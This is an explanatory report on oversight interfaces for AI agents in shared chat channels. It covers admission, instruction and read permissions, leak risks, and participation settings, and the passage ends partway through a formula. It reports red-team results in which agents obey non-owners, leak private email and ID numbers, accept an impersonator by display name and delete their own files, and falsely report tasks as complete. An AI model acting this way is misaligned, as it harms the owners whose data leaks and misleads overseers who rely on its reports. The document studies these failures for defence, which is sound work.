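# Human oversight interfaces for AI agents in group chats and shared channels

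## How AI agents take part in group channels

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps, such as posting messages, editing files, running programs or calling other online services. By 2026, companies and online communities were adding agents to their channels, the shared message spaces in Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord and ordinary group chats. An agent in a channel reads some or all of the messages, replies where others can see it, and can use what it has read to act elsewhere. Human oversight means that people can direct the agent, see what it does, correct it and stop it. The oversight interface is the part of the software that lets them do this, such as permission screens, status lines, approval buttons, labels and logs.

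### From IRC bots to agents

Programs have taken part in chat channels for more than thirty years. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), which describes the early internet text chat system IRC, mentions "automatons", chat clients controlled by "either an AI or other interactive program". The protocol includes a type of message, the notice, that no program may answer automatically, because two automatons that answered each other might never stop.

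Eggdrop, a widely used IRC bot, was created around December 1993 to end the constant fights in one channel. According to the project's history, Eggdrop (2010), the bot works "while looking just like a normal user on the channel". It kept out abusers, gave operator status to people on its list, logged events and hosted games, and its users extended it with scripts. Each response followed a rule written in advance, so a suspicious member could in principle ask to read the script.

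Companies later began using bots at work. GitHub, the code-hosting company, had a bot called Hubot in its Campfire chat rooms that released code and gave staff access to the build server, according to GitHub's *Say Hello to Hubot*. This meant that a message typed in a chat room could now change a live website. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub Open Sources a Chat Bot That Can Share with Other Robots* (2011) reports that GitHub published a rewritten version as open source in October 2011.

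Platforms then began to support bots officially. Telegram (2015) opened its bot platform on 24 June 2015 and required every bot's username to end in "bot". Slack followed that December with a bot platform and a directory of apps, as Fortune (2017) recounts. On such platforms, a bot has an app account, a type of account that the platform marks as software, which is a mark Eggdrop lacked.

Hubot matched commands to scripts, whereas an agent built on a language model takes a request in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced one such product for Slack on 23 June 2026. Each channel gets a single shared Claude, which anyone there can mention by name, and it splits the task into stages and answers in a thread. According to Anthropic's own figure, 65% of its product team's code comes from its internal version of the product. Nuñez (2026),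 in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, reported the launch of Slack Code on 20 August, with dedicated channels in which a team can watch and steer coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel. Slack has since opened these channels to any developer's agent. People also run OpenClaw, an open-source framework that links a model of their choice to Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and other services.

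### One message, from arrival to reply

An agent in a channel needs an account, a feed of messages, a language model, memory, tools, and a program that connects them.

Slack's *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel* explains that an agent's account in Slack is a bot user with an explicit list of scopes, or named permissions, that administrators approve. The platform determines which messages the agent receives. By default, Telegram shows a bot in a group only the messages relevant to it. Slack gives an app access to the messages people exchange with it, and to a channel's data once someone adds the app to that channel.

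The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the connecting program has to supply everything it needs each time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes how OpenClaw does this. A few text files hold the agent's persona, operating instructions, notes on tools and a profile of its user, and the framework puts them into the model's context (the text it works from) on every turn. Longer-term memory consists of a curated file, daily logs and a search tool. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so a remark in the channel can change how it treats everyone there days later.

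Unlike a chatbot, an agent has tools that let it run commands on a computer, browse the web, send email or change a code repository.

Suppose a member of an engineering channel names the agent and asks why last night's build failed. In outline, this happens:

1. The platform delivers the message to the connecting program, which OpenClaw calls the gateway, along with identifiers for the sender and the channel.
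2. The gateway checks whether the message is a trigger, an event that should make the agent act. This one is, because it mentions the agent. Under other settings any message would do.
3. The gateway assembles the context: standing instructions, memory, some of the recent conversation, the new message, and a list of tools that the model may call.
4. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, here to fetch the build log. The gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop can go round once or dozens of times.
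5. Once the model returns a reply with no further tool request, the gateway posts it under the agent's account, usually in a thread below the question.
6. The agent may write a note to its memory.

Members see the question and the answer, but they see the loop in step 4, where the agent changes files and sends emails, only if the interface displays it. Authority is another weakness, because by step 3 the sender's name is just more text in the context. It may influence the model, but a rule about who can order what is reliable only if the gateway or the platform enforces it. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority.

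### Heartbeats and timed jobs

A person starts that sequence, but a timer can also start an agent's turn. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw used a timer it called a heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour under some login methods, the gateway ran the model with a standing prompt to read a short checklist and raise anything that needed attention. The checklist might cover urgent email or a blocked task. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed all-clear code, which the gateway discarded. The 30-minute interval produces 48 turns a day, and nobody sees any of them if there is nothing to raise.

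A timed job, or cron job, runs at a set time instead, such as seven every morning for a briefing. It can run in a fresh session with no memory of the surrounding conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, its output can go to a chat channel, a webhook (an automatic message to another program), or nowhere.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how each old heartbeat becomes an ordinary job with its own schedule and run history. A new installation gets one "Proactive check" every 30 minutes, which reports to the owner in a direct message. The older settings included an option to send output to the conversation the agent had used last, and if that was a group, its members could see the result of a private check. A direct message to the owner avoids this, but gives the channel's other members no sign that the checks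 run at all. Under the new rules, a migrated job with no delivery route still runs, so an agent can act on schedule without anyone receiving its output.

There is also a bookkeeping problem. OpenClaw's heartbeat prompt went to the model as a user message. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* sets out the same arrangement for another framework, Hermes, in which a recurring prompt enters an idle conversation as if a user had typed it. A timer and a person can thus look alike from the model's side, and anyone who later asks who told the agent to do something needs a record that kept them apart. (OpenClaw did flag heartbeat runs internally.)

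Slack lets people set up recurring tasks for an agent. Claude Tag can schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project over hours or days. If someone turns on its "ambient" behaviour, it also posts updates without being asked and follows up on threads that have gone quiet.

### What changes when the chat has an audience

In a one-to-one chat, the person who asks also reads the answer and usually bears the consequences. In a group, these roles can fall to different people.

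An agent in a group channel first has to work out what counts as a request. The developer krasserm points out in *From single-user to multi-party conversational AI* that agents made for one user respond to every input, and that most group deployments keep this pattern by having people mention the agent with a complete question. To follow the group's conversation itself, an agent would have to pick its task out of an exchange between several people and know when to stay silent. krasserm proposes a separate layer that monitors the chat and passes on a self-contained query when a condition is met, such as two statements contradicting each other. He lists acting on behalf of individual members as an unsolved problem.

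People in a channel also have unequal authority. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that earlier tools were "very single player", whereas with Claude Tag everyone in the channel can see the work and steer it. This helps oversight because a colleague may notice a mistake that the requester missed. But it also lets a new contractor and the head of the department instruct the agent in the same way. When their instructions conflict, there has to be a rule for which to follow, and simply following the most recent message is a poor one.

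One person adds the agent to a channel, and it may then use messages from everyone else, most of whom never chose it. Its replies go to the whole channel, perhaps including people who don't have access to the document it drew on. Showing the model's reasoning next to its answer helps an owner supervise the agent when they are alone with it, but OpenClaw advises leaving this optional feature off in group chats because it can leak more internal detail than the owner wants.

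Finally, an agent may work with nobody watching. Twenty people may be able to see the thread, but each can reasonably assume that the requester is following it. Meanwhile, the requester may have stepped away because the product is sold as working without them. How often this happens would have to be measured.

People in different roles want different things from an agent's interface. The owner is the person or organisation that set up the agent and can change or withdraw its permissions. Owners want the agent to be useful, and they need to know when it fails, overspends or takes orders from a stranger. An administrator sets the rules for a whole workspace or server, including which agents anyone may install. Administrators seldom read the channels where agents take part, so they need an inventory of agents, limits that are enforced automatically, and a log.

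Moderators enforce a community's rules in its channels, often as volunteers and often without access to the agent's settings. When an agent floods a channel, a moderator needs to recognise the account as automated, silence it immediately and find out which human is responsible for it. Members include everyone in the channel, whether or not they wanted an agent there. They need to know that the agent is present, what it can read and whether a given reply came from software, and they need a way to object.

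In a small Discord server, one person may be owner, administrator and moderator. In a company, separate departments fill these roles, and their interests diverge. For example, an owner may be very pleased with an agent that summarises every discussion, even if the people it summarises are not.

### The Agents of Chaos study

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on two Discord servers and invited people to try to break them. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared the first server and used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Doug and Mira were on the second and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. People gave them instructions and followed their progress mainly through Discord, though the agents also had email accounts.

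The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with full administrative rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some as owners and others as "non-owners", the study's term for anyone without administrative authority over the agent. The researchers tried impersonation, social pressure and hidden instructions, and also tried to waste resources. The paper documents eleven failures, one of which happened after the two weeks ended, and five other attempts that did not go as the researchers expected, mostly because the agents resisted.

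The study shows that such failures can happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, unlike most colleagues. The software was at an early stage. Setup frequently needed human help, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study, on 10 February.

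The study has two more limits that matter for oversight. First, people started most of the agents' actions. The agents very rarely used heartbeats or timed jobs to pursue goals on their own, even when told to act autonomously, and tended to ask for detailed instructions instead. The study is therefore a much better test of agents that listen to the wrong person than of agents that start work unprompted. Second, the study did not compare interfaces. A case can show that a missing control led to damage, but we can only guess, often reasonably, whether a particular button or warning would have prevented it.

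### Four moments of oversight

Oversight divides fairly naturally by time, because who is present and what they can still change vary from moment to moment. The failed build is again the example.

Before the agent acts, people decide who may install it, who may instruct it, what it can read and which events trigger it. If the agent has read-only access to the repository, an unclear request for a fix cannot damage the code. Owners and administrators make most of these decisions without knowing what members will later ask for.

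While an agent works, channel members need some view of what it is doing. For example, the agent might find the faulty line but edit the wrong branch, and a colleague who sees this may redirect it. Approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person's consent, also belong at this stage, but they help only if someone with the right knowledge is there to answer.

A moderator who removes an agent's account from a channel ends its part in that conversation but may not stop the agent, because the program runs separately from the account. It may still be running on the owner's computer, with its other tools connected and its next timed job scheduled. Slack, for instance, provides the channel but leaves the agent and the systems that run it to whoever built them. Stopping the agent completely may therefore require someone whom nobody in the channel can contact.

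After an agent acts, someone has to establish who asked for what, what the agent read and what it changed. A good record helps people repair damage and assign blame, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. The agent's own summary is not a sufficient record, because in several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, the agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted it.

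## Who can add an agent, instruct it and decide what it reads

People decide much of what an agent can do in a channel before it receives any messages. They make three separate decisions that are easy to confuse: whether the agent is in the channel (admission), whose messages it acts on (instruction), and which messages, files and histories it can read when it composes a reply (context access).

In the failed-build example, an administrator may have approved the agent, forty engineers may be able to ask it for a fix, and someone else may have chosen which code repositories it can open. If the software doesn't separate these permissions, anyone who can talk to the agent can also direct it and read whatever it can read.

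### Default settings in Slack, Teams, Discord and OpenClaw

The defaults below come from Slack's developer guide *Agent design*, Anthropic's administrator documentation for Claude Tag (in public beta), Microsoft's administrator documentation for the Teams Channel Agent (in public preview), and OpenClaw's *Groups*.

| | Who adds it | Who can instruct it | What it can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
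| Agents in Slack generally | Administrators approve its named permissions | Workspace members, but not guests | Only what the person asking could open, if the developer follows the guide |
| Claude Tag in Slack | An Owner connects the workspace, then people invite it to channels | Anyone in the channel | Whatever administrators attach to the channel, plus a search of public channels |
| Teams Channel Agent | Teams adds it automatically to new channels | Any licensed user whom the administrator has enabled | The channel's messages, files and meetings, but no file that the asker can't open |
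| OpenClaw, on Discord and elsewhere | The owner, who lists the permitted groups | People the owner's lists allow, if they mention it | The request and recent messages, including quotes from people who can't instruct it |

In Teams, an agent can appear without anyone choosing to add it. Microsoft allows the Channel Agent by default and puts one in every new channel that an eligible user creates, except in schools and universities, where automatic creation is off by default. A team owner can stop ordinary members from adding apps, but a channel that one of those members creates still gets the agent. Only the IT administrator can switch off automatic creation, so an owner who has changed the app setting could reasonably but wrongly believe that they control which agents are added.

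Someone with the Owner role in the company's Claude organisation adds Claude Tag by pairing it with the Slack workspace. According to Anthropic, it starts with no access of its own to outside systems. Owners can have Claude automatically join new public channels whose names match a pattern, such as those starting with "inc-", and can block other name patterns. If a name matches both, the block applies. About once a week, the product also sends the person who connected the workspace a message suggesting more public channels to add it to.

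On Discord, someone with authority over the server has to let a bot's account in. An OpenClaw agent's owner then configures which servers and channels it serves. WhatsApp has no equivalent admission step. OpenClaw runs on the owner's personal account there, so it can see any group the owner belongs to, even though the other members admitted only the owner.

The products also differ in how finely they let someone restrict who can instruct the agent. One setting limits Claude Tag to members of the company's Claude organisation, and the Enterprise plan can restrict it by role, but no setting limits it to named people in one channel. A company that wants only its release managers to instruct Claude in a release channel therefore has to keep everyone else out of the channel or restrict them across the whole workspace. A member without the right role who mentions Claude gets a private refusal.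 If that person replies in a thread that a permitted colleague started, the model still receives the reply, marked as coming from someone who can't use Claude. It may read the message but is not supposed to act on it.

OpenClaw lets an owner vary the agent's tools by sender. For example, the owner can let everyone in a group ask the agent questions but block all except one person from having it run commands on the computer. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, approving someone for direct messages does not let them instruct the agent in groups.

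The person who controls what an agent can read may rarely talk to it. An Owner of Claude Tag can delegate one channel's repositories and credentials to a channel manager, perhaps a team lead. In Teams, the Channel Agent drafts a summary after a meeting it has joined, and users have 24 hours to approve or reject it. If nobody responds, the agent adds the summary to its knowledge and can use it to answer any member of the channel, including people who weren't at the meeting and can't open the transcript. Anyone who would object has to respond within those 24 hours, and may miss the deadline if they are away.

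### How OpenClaw handles a group message

Most of these products make their decisions out of sight. OpenClaw documents the order of its checks, which the gateway carries out before the model receives a request:

1. The gateway reads the group policy, which the owner sets to "open", "disabled" or "allowlist". If it is "disabled", the gateway drops the message.
2. Under "allowlist", the default, the gateway checks the message against the owner's lists of permitted groups and senders. An empty list blocks everything. Under "open", the gateway skips this check.
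3. If the group requires a mention and the message has none, the gateway doesn't start a reply but stores the message for context. On most platforms, a reply to one of the agent's own messages counts as a mention.
4. Anything that gets this far becomes a request, and the agent's final answer normally goes to the whole group.

The owner can turn off the mention requirement for a particular group. The agent then treats ordinary messages there as requests by default, but the owner can choose to have it receive them as background that needs no answer.

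Suppose Dana runs OpenClaw on her own WhatsApp account. She has permitted one group, "Site team", and two senders, herself and Omar. She also belongs to a group for her street, which she has not listed.

A neighbour asks in the street group: "@openclaw, when do they collect the bins?" The policy is "allowlist" and the group isn't on the list, so the gateway drops the message. It does this before checking for mentions, so mentioning the agent makes no difference.

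Omar then writes in "Site team": "The client has moved the launch to Friday." The group and the sender both pass the checks, but the agent doesn't reply because he hasn't mentioned it. The gateway keeps his message.

Two hours later, Dana writes in the same group: "@openclaw, draft the launch announcement." This message passes every check. The gateway adds the stored messages to the context, so the model receives Omar's remark along with Dana's request, and the draft gives Friday as the date.

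This result is useful, and it is why the gateway keeps unanswered messages. But Omar was talking to Dana, and he couldn't tell from the lack of a reply that software had kept what he wrote. Mention gating limits interruptions, but a member could easily mistake it for a limit on what the agent reads. Dana can set the stored history to zero. If she had, the agent would have had to ask her for the date or guess.

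The sender list has a similar gap. Suppose Lee is in "Site team" but not on Dana's list. Lee can't trigger the agent, but if Dana quotes Lee's message in a request, the model receives the quoted text, so Lee could still influence the answer. This happens because OpenClaw's lists by default control who can trigger the agent, not whose words it receives. The contextVisibility setting can exclude all quotes and history from people who aren't on the list, or allow a message the asker explicitly quotes and exclude everything else from them. The stricter option would make the agent miss large parts of many conversations. The looser one seems a sensible compromise for a group that includes strangers, since the asker has at least chosen what to quote.

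An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Groups* describes this filtering as planned work and warns that behaviour varies between platforms. The newer edition lists nine platforms that apply it, and the gateway leaves out the extra context when it doesn't recognise a combination of settings. The earlier edition also describes a chat command that switches a WhatsApp group between replying to mentions and replying to everything. Only the owner can use it, so other permitted senders can't make the agent reply to every message in the group.

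OpenClaw keeps a separate conversation for each group, but an agent normally uses the same workspace and memory for all of them. So something Dana tells the agent privately can end up in notes that it also uses in "Site team". She can confine the group's work to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without access to her files. If her private and public uses must never mix, OpenClaw recommends running a second agent.

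### Whose access counts

An agent's account can often open more than any one person who talks to it can. If the agent used all that access for everyone, a junior employee could get the contents of a confidential file just by asking. Slack's guide therefore tells developers that an agent shouldn't read or use anything the person asking couldn't open on their own. The rule covers documents and records in connected systems, as well as transcripts and notes from huddles, Slack's live calls.

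The guide recommends how developers should build agents, but Claude Tag, one of the best-known agents in Slack, doesn't behave this way. In a channel, Claude uses its own accounts in GitHub, the data warehouse and other systems, with the connections that an administrator has attached to that channel. Anthropic says, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." It confirms that if a connection in the channel can open a document, Claude can read and summarise it there for someone who can't open it themselves.

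Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* makes two arguments for giving agents their own accounts. First, agents increasingly act on schedules or in response to events, when the person who set the task has logged off and there is no current user whose permissions the agent could borrow. Second, when three engineers and a product manager are steering the same work, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. Separate accounts also make it easier to withdraw access, since an administrator can revoke one identity instead of searching through dozens of personal ones.

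Software outside the model also enforces the limits on the channel. Claude works in an isolated environment without the stored credentials. When it needs an outside service, a network component called Agent Proxy checks the request against a list of permitted destinations and attaches the credential itself. A persuasive message in the channel can't add a destination to that list, but it can still get Claude to use a permitted connection, so the choice of connections matters a great deal.

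The main objection is that channel membership becomes a form of file access. Even if a repository has a carefully kept list of readers, once an administrator connects it to a channel, anyone there can read it through Claude. Whoever can add people to the channel can then add readers to the repository, perhaps without realising it. Anthropic points out that administrators can set each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. That would work if someone revisited the setting whenever the membership changed. The same article says that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice in a large channel where one member, such as an intern, should have little access.

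Claude has a separate identity and memory in each private channel, so what it learns in one doesn't appear in the wider workspace. Public channels share one identity across the workspace. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement that a Claude set up for sales wouldn't give engineers access to sales data or tools, but that depends on how administrators set these boundaries.

Anthropic plans an optional further check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the asker's own permissions allow it. For requests from people, this would bring Claude Tag close to Slack's rule. Scheduled work would still need a different check, because there is no asker whose permissions could be checked.

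### When the asker can open the file but the audience can't

Slack's rule can fail even when an agent follows it exactly. Suppose Maya, who runs a department, asks the agent in a project channel with twelve members whether there is money for another engineer. The agent may use the budget spreadsheet because Maya can open it. It replies in the thread, where the whole channel can read it, that £40,000 remains after the two current engineers' salaries of £61,000 and £74,000.

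Maya was entitled to that answer, but the two engineers now know each other's pay, and a contractor who had no access to the spreadsheet knows what both of them earn.

Slack's rule requires only that the person asking can open the file, but the reply goes to twelve people. A reply discloses nothing new to anyone only if every reader can open every file it draws on. Even this check holds only at the moment of posting, because someone who joins the channel next month can usually scroll back and read the reply.

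In its guide, Slack advises developers to consider the audience in a channel, and to send private information only in direct messages, private channels or ephemeral messages, which only one person can see. But a private channel isn't always enough. For example, Maya's channel could be private and still include the contractor.

A private reply to Maya would have prevented the leak, but the other eleven would have seen a question with no answer, and none of them could have pointed out that the agent used last year's spreadsheet. Oversight by colleagues is one of the main attractions of an agent in a shared channel, and private replies remove it for the answers that draw on sensitive material. Maya may also copy the reply into the thread herself, although she would at least have read it first.

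Microsoft's Channel Agent lets the person asking decide. If Maya can open the file but others in the conversation can't, the agent asks whether she wants to share the response, which she can review first. It also asks when it can't establish whether everyone has access. This seems the best of the available defaults, because it interrupts people only when there is a known or possible mismatch in access. But it depends on Maya noticing the salaries and remembering who is in the channel. A prompt that named the members without access would help her more than a general question about sharing.

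The protection follows file permissions, so it doesn't cover a meeting summary that the agent has already added to its knowledge. The agent displays a source's sensitivity label above its answer, but the answer doesn't inherit the label's controls, and people can pass it on. Microsoft also warns that Channel Agents may gather context across Information Barriers, which some organisations use to keep groups of employees from communicating with each other.

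In Claude Tag, Claude normally uses only the channel's access. The exception is personal connectors, which link a person's calendar, email and other services to their own Claude account. When a request needs one, the requester gets a prompt that only they can see, and can allow it, allow it with review, or refuse. If they choose review, they see every result before Claude posts it. If they allow it without review, Claude holds back only the results that a sensitive-content check flags, such as pay, health information or unannounced plans. Other people's requests in the thread can't use the requester's connectors.

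The content check does not test whether the other members have the same access as the person asking. It could block a salary figure in a channel where everyone works in payroll, and allow an ordinary-looking paragraph from a file that half the channel can't open. Anthropic calls the check a screen, not a guarantee, and recommends full review for sensitive topics. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require full review for every message that uses a personal connector.

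The strictest remedy is a narrowest-audience rule, under which the agent uses only what every reader could open. Claude Tag applies a rough version when a channel includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor or client. By default, Claude simply stops working there. Administrators can choose a setting called "Channel only" instead, which removes everything Claude inherits from the workspace, including repositories and instructions, along with its memory of the channel itself. Connections that an administrator attached directly to the channel remain, and guests can benefit from those too. (Guests can put questions to Claude under this setting, whereas Slack's guide says that they can't use agents at all.)

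According to Anthropic's documentation, one guest in a channel reduces what Claude can do for everybody. If a guest joins during a conversation, Claude restarts it with the reduced access when a workspace member next sends a message. Claude can't search the workspace while a guest is present, even if an administrator has chosen "Full access", because the results might include something the guest couldn't see. In most such channels, it posts a notice when the first guest arrives and another when the last one leaves, so members know why its answers have changed.

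Guests are easy to handle because the platform already marks them. Keeping Maya's engineers from learning each other's salaries is harder, because the agent would have to compare the permissions of all twelve members, across every system it uses, each time it answered. In a large channel, there may also be so few files that everyone can open that the agent has little to work with. The strict rule therefore makes sense where outsiders are present or a leak would do serious damage, and asking before posting is probably better elsewhere.

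### When the wrong person gives the order

All these rules assume that the agent knows who is asking and refuses people without authority. Shapira and colleagues tested this assumption in the Agents of Chaos study, where they put no restrictions on the agents' tools.

In their second case, a researcher who was not the owner asked Doug and Mira to do tasks on their machines, such as listing, creating and transferring files. The agents did most of them without involving their owner, even when the request had no clear purpose. Another non-owner obtained 124 email records from Ash, with senders, subjects and internal message numbers, most of them for emails that had nothing to do with that person. Ash then supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails.

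The agents' refusals depended on whether a request looked suspicious, which protected their owners unevenly. One agent, Doug, refused a non-owner's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave out the owner's private email address while refusing.

In the third case, the team planted sensitive details in a mailbox that Jarvis managed for a fictional owner. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for a Social Security number but later disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, in the unredacted text of an email. Jarvis had evidently treated the number as sensitive when the request named it. It needed a check on whether the requester had any right to read the mailbox, because that check would work the same way however someone worded the request.

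In both cases, anyone allowed to talk to the agent could in effect also direct it and read its owner's data. OpenClaw's settings for individual senders might have prevented some of the damage, since a gateway that reserves file commands for the owner works even if the model fails to recognise a bad request. Email is harder to restrict because an owner may well want the agent to answer a supplier's question about the supplier's own order, so blocking all mail access for non-owners would make the agent less useful. The mail tool would have to release only the messages that the supplier had sent or received.

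In the eighth case, a non-owner whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, did not match the owner's, and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name as proof of ownership. It followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, and the impostor was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

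So Ash could tell the two accounts apart, but only while the evidence was in the conversation. Authority has to rest on an account identifier that doesn't change and that applies in every channel, and the software has to check it each time. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions as a partial remedy. This would give Ash the same ID to check against in every channel, but it leaves the comparison to the model, and these agents could edit their own instructions. A check in the gateway, before the model receives the request, avoids both problems.

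The gateway can make the same mistake if its developers choose the wrong identifier. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 used display names to check whether Discord senders were permitted. An advisory on OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a similar fault for Slack that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.3. Even an owner who had listed the right people as trusted could have been exposed.

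OpenClaw has also tightened its rules for Telegram. According to the earlier edition of its documentation, owners could list permitted senders by username. In the newer edition, OpenClaw accepts only numeric user IDs and logs a warning if it finds a username. The setting that gives particular senders more tools still accepts either a display name or an ID. An owner who uses it to decide who can run commands should choose the ID, even though long numbers are harder to read and check. A good interface would show the current name beside each ID but use only the ID to decide what a sender can do.

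A stable identifier proves which account sent a message, but not who was using the account. Elsewhere in the study, two agents received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's Discord account. They asked that same account and treated its answer as proof, a check that would not have exposed a real thief. Before an irreversible action, an agent needs confirmation by some route that can't be controlled from the account in question.

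Identifiers do not carry over between services, so a Discord ID cannot show whether an email comes from the owner. OpenClaw lets an owner define a group of trusted senders once and reuse it across platforms, which reduces the chance that one service has a stricter list than another. Someone still has to remove people from the group when they leave the team.

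## Controls on when an agent speaks

People in a channel write most of their messages to each other, even if all of them may instruct the agent. The participation setting determines which messages the agent answers and whether it can speak without being asked.

Suppose two engineers are discussing last night's failed build. The agent can open the build log, which shows that a security certificate expired at midnight, but neither engineer has thought to ask it. What happens next depends on the setting:

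| Setting | What the agent does | Missed help | Interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent unless mentioned | Nothing, until someone names it | The engineers may search for an hour for something the agent could have told them | Only the replies that people request |
| Replies in threads only | Answers beneath a message, outside the main conversation | Anyone who doesn't open the thread misses the answer | Less in the main channel, but people have more threads to check |
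| Asks before contributing | Offers to explain the failure and waits | The answer comes late, or never if nobody responds | A short question, which everyone reads if the agent asks in public |
| Speaks unprompted | Posts the cause straight away | Little, if it judges well | Every wrong or needless message reaches the whole channel |

The thread setting controls where the agent replies, so an owner can combine it with any of the others.

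By default, both OpenClaw and Claude Tag stay silent unless mentioned. The drawback is hard to see because people don't notice the answers they never got. In its marketing for "proactive" agents, Slack gives the example of an agent that spots an IT fault from a cluster of bug reports before it becomes an outage. Users couldn't have asked about the fault because they didn't know it existed. But this is Slack's account of what such an agent might do, with no measured results.

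A user of the virtual world Second Life made a similar complaint in an undated post, *Feature Request*. After a software change, AI characters there replied only to people who addressed them by name. This stopped the spam, but the characters could no longer liven up a club or a role-play, even if their owners had described them as talkative. The software limit overrode the owner's instructions to the model, which annoyed this owner but is what someone trying to quiet an agent would want.

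### Brainstorming with Koala

The most direct evidence on these settings comes from text chat. *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies at IBM with Koala, an agent that took part in Slack channels.

Koala had a reactive version, which answered only when addressed, and a proactive version. In the proactive version, the language model drafted a reply to each human message and scored the reply from 0 to 100 for how much it would add to the conversation. The software posted the reply only if the score was high enough. Because the model was unreliable at working out whom a message was for, the team added fixed rules. Koala always answered a message that contained its name and stayed silent if the message named another participant. It could not post during a silence, because it drafted replies only in response to human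 messages.

For the first study, the team recruited 18 employees who had worked together before, in six groups of three. Each group brainstormed for three minutes without Koala, then with the reactive version, then with the proactive one. Koala supplied 73% of the ideas in the rounds it joined and a third of the ideas the groups chose as their best. Thirteen of the 18 people preferred the reactive version, and nobody preferred to work without Koala.

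People in all six groups said the proactive version distracted them. One participant compared it to a "pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate". Another struggled to build on colleagues' ideas because everything moved so fast.

A setting that keeps an agent quiet until someone asks can't stop a group from relying on it too early. One group using the reactive version of Koala began by asking it to answer the whole question, then mostly narrowed down its suggestions. A member felt this had left less room for unusual ideas. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams with an AI companion listed 48% more possible impacts than human-only teams. They found it useful when stuck or short of time, but some worried that it was steering them.

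Every group used the proactive version last, so tiredness may have counted against it. The exercise also lasted only three minutes, and a long message from an agent takes up much more of the available time there than in a channel that people check throughout the day.

Nine months later, 14 of the 18 came back to try Koala II, which had a newer model, a revised prompt and a settings panel that any member could use at any time. They could make Koala reactive or proactive, and set the minimum score for a proactive reply to 90, 75 or 50. They could also send its replies to a thread, or truncate messages of more than 1,000 characters and put the full text in a thread.

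The groups brainstormed once, went through the panel with a moderator, and brainstormed again. They rated the controls' usefulness 4.46 out of 5 on average (SD 0.66). No group switched to the reactive version, though most of the original participants had preferred it the first time.

The controls may not be what made Koala II's unprompted contributions acceptable. Every group used Koala II once before seeing the panel, and participants already found it quieter and less intrusive than the original, so the new model and prompt may explain much of the improvement. Koala II was also proactive to begin with, so participants could keep it that way without changing anything. The 4.46 rating measures how much 14 people liked having the controls, shortly after a moderator had explained what each one was for, and not whether the controls reduced interruptions.

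Two of the controls confused or disappointed people. The panel described the required score as a threshold, so "high" made Koala speak less, but one participant expected "high" to mean more interaction. Labels such as "speaks rarely" and "speaks often" would have been clearer. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but found this more distracting because they had to look through the threads to keep up. Threads may well work better in a channel that people read over a day.

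Houde and colleagues derived a taxonomy of controls from both studies. Half of it covers the agent's behaviour: when it contributes, what it contributes and where. "When" includes the event that prompts a message, any filter on the draft, and how often the agent posts. For example, an agent could respond to a long pause, discard drafts with a low score and hold off while someone is typing. "What" includes the length and tone of its messages and how adventurous its ideas are.

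Participants in the Koala study most liked the idea of choosing a role for the agent. Their second choice was telling it in the chat how to behave, and their third was picking a persona. Several also wanted detailed settings beneath these options. Giving instructions in the chat is convenient, but everyone has to read them and the agent may misunderstand. One participant suggested that when someone complains that Koala talks too much, it should offer the relevant setting for a person to change. This seems a good compromise, because people can complain in ordinary words and the software still applies the change exactly.

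### How sure an agent should be before it interrupts

Houde and colleagues picked their three thresholds by experimenting. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had set out a more general approach in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Software can't be certain what a person wants, so it should estimate the probability that they want help and compare the expected value of acting with the expected value of doing nothing. If *p* is that probability and *u* is the value of each outcome, it should act when

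*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted) > *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

The threshold is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal. Horvitz also treated asking the person as a third option with its own values. Asking tends to be best at middling probabilities, when help is likely enough to be useful that the software shouldn't ignore the chance, but not likely enough for it to go ahead without asking.

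Horvitz had a single user in mind. As an illustration of how this might work in a group, suppose that a useful message is worth *B* to the person who needs it, and that a useless one costs each of *n* readers *c* in lost attention. The agent should then speak if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*nc*, which is the same as *p* > *nc* / (*B* + *nc*)

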